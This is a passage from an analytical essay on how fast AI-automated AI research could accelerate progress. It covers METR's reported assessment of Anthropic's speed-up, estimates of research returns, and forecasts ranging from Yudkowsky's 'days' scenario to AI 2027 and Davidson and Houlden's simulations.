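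The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models.

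The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it. The second trend was 1.9 times as steep (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about as much progress on the index in one year as it used to make in two.

The data from public models alone, as thezvi notes, could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend, which makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

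However, the confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index also consists mainly of tasks that software can easily check. Finally, Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

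Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this conclusion partly on internal evidence that the public can't see.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view that AI alone had not yet doubled the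 pace.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers who really were 12 times as productive would make progress almost four times as fast, which is more than METR's high figure of 3.

AI seems to reduce labour more than waiting time. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try many more. METR heard that AI mostly assists people and can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, although staff described early signs that this could change. A company can double its pace by saving labour even if its training runs take as long as before.

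The assessment contains limited evidence of how long each generation takes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, or roughly one every month or two. But the runs may have overlapped, and nobody outside the company knows whether each needed the previous model or started from the same pretrained network. If they were three dependent rounds, each still took weeks.

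METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more information. None of these four limits directly measures serial time.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own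 analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed this person's work.

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration.

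A pace of twice the old rate would have to double almost six more times to reach 122 times the old rate. That would take about six years if the pace doubled every year, or about a year and a half if it doubled every three months. METR's data cover too short a period to show which is closer, or whether the pace will keep rising.

### What estimates of r imply

Forecasters often use r, the returns to research effort, to estimate whether progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

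Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for computer vision. In their simulation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Chan and colleagues estimate 1.2 to 1.9, which is entirely above the threshold of 1.

Even within that narrower range, the speed of the acceleration varies a lot. In the standard equation, the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start is

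t = 0.9 / (λ × (1 − 1/r) × g),

where g is the initial growth rate of software efficiency and λ measures the benefit of extra simultaneous researchers. Suppose λ is 0.5 and efficiency doubles every six months at first, so that g is about 1.39 a year.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | The same, after an immediate fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.8 years | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 3.9 years | 9 months |
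| 1.9 | 2.7 years | 7 months |

In the last column, replacing human researchers with AI makes progress five times as fast on the first day, and the time shown is for a further tenfold increase. The size of that first jump matters as much as r, but it can't be estimated from data on past software because people did that research. The data also provide little evidence about serial limits or Trammell's limit on parallel research.

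### Forecasts of months and years

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times its earlier pace within about a year and a half. A year of progress at the earlier pace would then take about five weeks. Their calculation includes some wasted effort among researchers working in parallel, but no limit on how much work they can do in parallel or how short a round can be. They discuss both limits separately, as reasons why progress could be slower.

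Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start their simulation when AI systems can do all AI research and assume that the stock of chips stays fixed. They vary three main quantities: the initial speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they compress more than ten years into less than one.

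A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from better software and more chips combined. Three years of such progress may or may not be enough to surpass the best human experts in nearly every field. Davidson and Houlden allow for diminishing returns to parallel researchers, but their model is continuous, so rounds have no minimum length. In Davidson's separate calculation about retraining, a first training run of 30 days made an explosion last about twice as long, which suggests how much a minimum length could matter.

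The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimates that it would take about a year to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that is much better than the best person at every cognitive task. A superhuman coder can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, and is fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The forecast's endpoint is more demanding than the one used here.

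They estimated how long people would need to make the same progress without AI help or more chips. Their central guesses were about 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to a far better AI researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence. They then divided this time by the speed-up at each stage, which rises from 5 at the start to 25, 250 and finally 2,000, reducing about 118 years of human work to roughly one year.

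This method's weakness is that it treats a speed-up in research as a speed-up in everything. A 90-day training run would have to finish in less than nine hours at 250 times the human pace, and in 65 minutes at 2,000 times. Faster researchers might find methods that don't need long runs, but the forecast includes no separate minimum time to test this against. It accounts for limits on labour and computing power only through the sizes of the speed-ups, which are largely judgements.

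In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that simulates coding, experiments and research taste together. In the new model, AI can set off an intelligence explosion without more chips if its research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Adding parallel coders brings diminishing returns, and a shortage of experiments can slow progress. The model handles limits on parallel work much better than the earlier forecast did, but scarce computing power is different from a minimum time for each round.

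AI progress in 2026 has been faster than some forecasters expected. According to thezvi, METR's result is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold that year. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts are about when automated research might start, and an early start doesn't shorten the rounds that follow.

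In November 2026, Patel wrote that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects these systems to make so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

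Patel changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel also notes that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This increase is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but seven times as much spending need not produce seven times as much research.

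The 88 hours are the most direct evidence for fast progress, but testing a training method, unlike checking a proof, usually takes an experiment. Patel's forecast is based on the analogy with mathematics and includes no minimum length for a round or limit on the number of researchers working in parallel. A year allows for some waiting, since twenty dependent rounds could take 18 days each.

### The case for days

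Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of a much faster takeoff. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that an AI able to improve itself could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. His argument starts with how slow the brain is. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times. He therefore considered it physically possible to build a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

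This directly answers the claim that insights must come in sequence. Even if each of a hundred discoveries needed a year of thought and depended on the one before, the whole chain would take less than an hour. The argument doesn't rely on extra copies, so limits on parallel work don't affect it.

Yudkowsky's second argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), concerns how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. As humans evolved from earlier apes, natural selection kept producing more capable brains over a few million years, with no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. He takes this as evidence that intelligence does not run into steeply diminishing returns near the human level. A mind that could deliberately redesign itself should do better than blind selection.

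He also thinks a system that improves its own ability to improve is unlikely to grow at a moderate pace. The process soon stops if each improvement leads to much smaller ones, and it accelerates if each leads to larger ones. Growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he sees no reason to expect that.

Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. In Enrico Fermi's pile in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Slightly more feedback could have made it grow far faster. The comparison illustrates how suddenly a process can change once it sustains itself, but also why the time between generations matters. Fermi could control the pile because a small share of its neutrons came out seconds late. If all of them had come out immediately,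 the reaction would have grown much faster with the same feedback.

The evidence from evolution is ambiguous in the same way. It may show that improvements to intelligence kept coming, but each step took many generations of about twenty years. It concerns the size of the returns, while the forecast of days also requires very short rounds.

Waiting for experiments could slow down even a fast mind, but Yudkowsky argues that people run many experiments because they learn so little from each one. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he suggests that a superintelligence could guess the laws of gravity from a few frames of video of a falling apple. Similarly, an AI system much more capable than today's researchers might predict which training method works from theory and a few short tests, and then need hardly any long ones. This would reduce both the number of dependent steps and the time each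 takes.

AI systems that predict which of two research ideas will do better provide some support for the argument that AI could do without long experiments, but their accuracy is far too low for that. The first automated researchers would also still need long experiments while building the later system that could do without them.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI could pass through the human range of ability very quickly, even without redesigning itself. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which had surpassed the best Go programs within days of starting from nothing. But the results of AI research are often slower or harder to judge than the result of a Go game.

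Yudkowsky's argument also came from a time when many people imagined an AI rewriting its own source code. In today's systems, most of the ability is in weights that come from training. The case for days would be much stronger if AI systems learned to edit those weights directly, or if repeated post-training and better harnesses could take an existing model to the end point. Nobody has shown whether this is possible. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the minimum serial time or the number of dependent rounds, so his argument supports the possibility of days more than any particular duration.

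### Where researchers disagree

AI researchers are divided too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 people from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally expected AI systems to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies.

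Company researchers may have seen evidence that academics had not, or they may be more optimistic because they chose to work at these companies. METR's assessment supports the first explanation a little, since the acceleration was clearer with unreleased models. Seventeen participants had also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at research for their own use. But seeing the same data doesn't guarantee agreement, since METR's team and Anthropic's staff both remained divided afterward.

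The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the same question in July 2025. According to its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), participants agreed that companies were already using AI to speed up their research but disagreed about how far this could go. Some expected explosive progress, while others expected bottlenecks to make progress level off. Because participants had different views of how AI research works, they could interpret the same new evidence in opposite ways.

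For example, people who expect an explosion can see a doubling of the pace as the start of an accelerating curve, while those who expect a plateau can see it as a one-time gain from automating the easier work, which leaves the slow steps in place. If an explosion is coming, the time between dependent models should keep shrinking along with the cost of research labour, but if a plateau is coming, that time should stop shrinking even as AI does a larger share of the work.

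Neither the interviews nor the workshop produced a model with a serial floor or a limit on parallel work. The forecasts themselves deal with serial time in different ways:

| Forecast | End point | Duration | Treatment of serial time and parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Far beyond human ability | Weeks or hours | Faster thinking shortens serial work; models neither a floor nor a parallel limit |
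| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Much better than the best person at every cognitive task | About a year from a superhuman coder | No floor; includes limits on labour only in its estimated speed-ups |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | More than three years of AI progress | Less than a year, with about 60% probability | No floor; diminishing returns to parallel researchers |
| The same | More than ten years of AI progress | Less than a year, with about 20% probability | The same |
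| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Ten times the earlier pace of progress | About 1.5 years | No floor in the estimate; diminishing returns, with both limits discussed separately |
| Patel, 2026 | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, soon after a year of greatly compressed progress | Argues from mathematics; no floor or parallel limit in the forecast |
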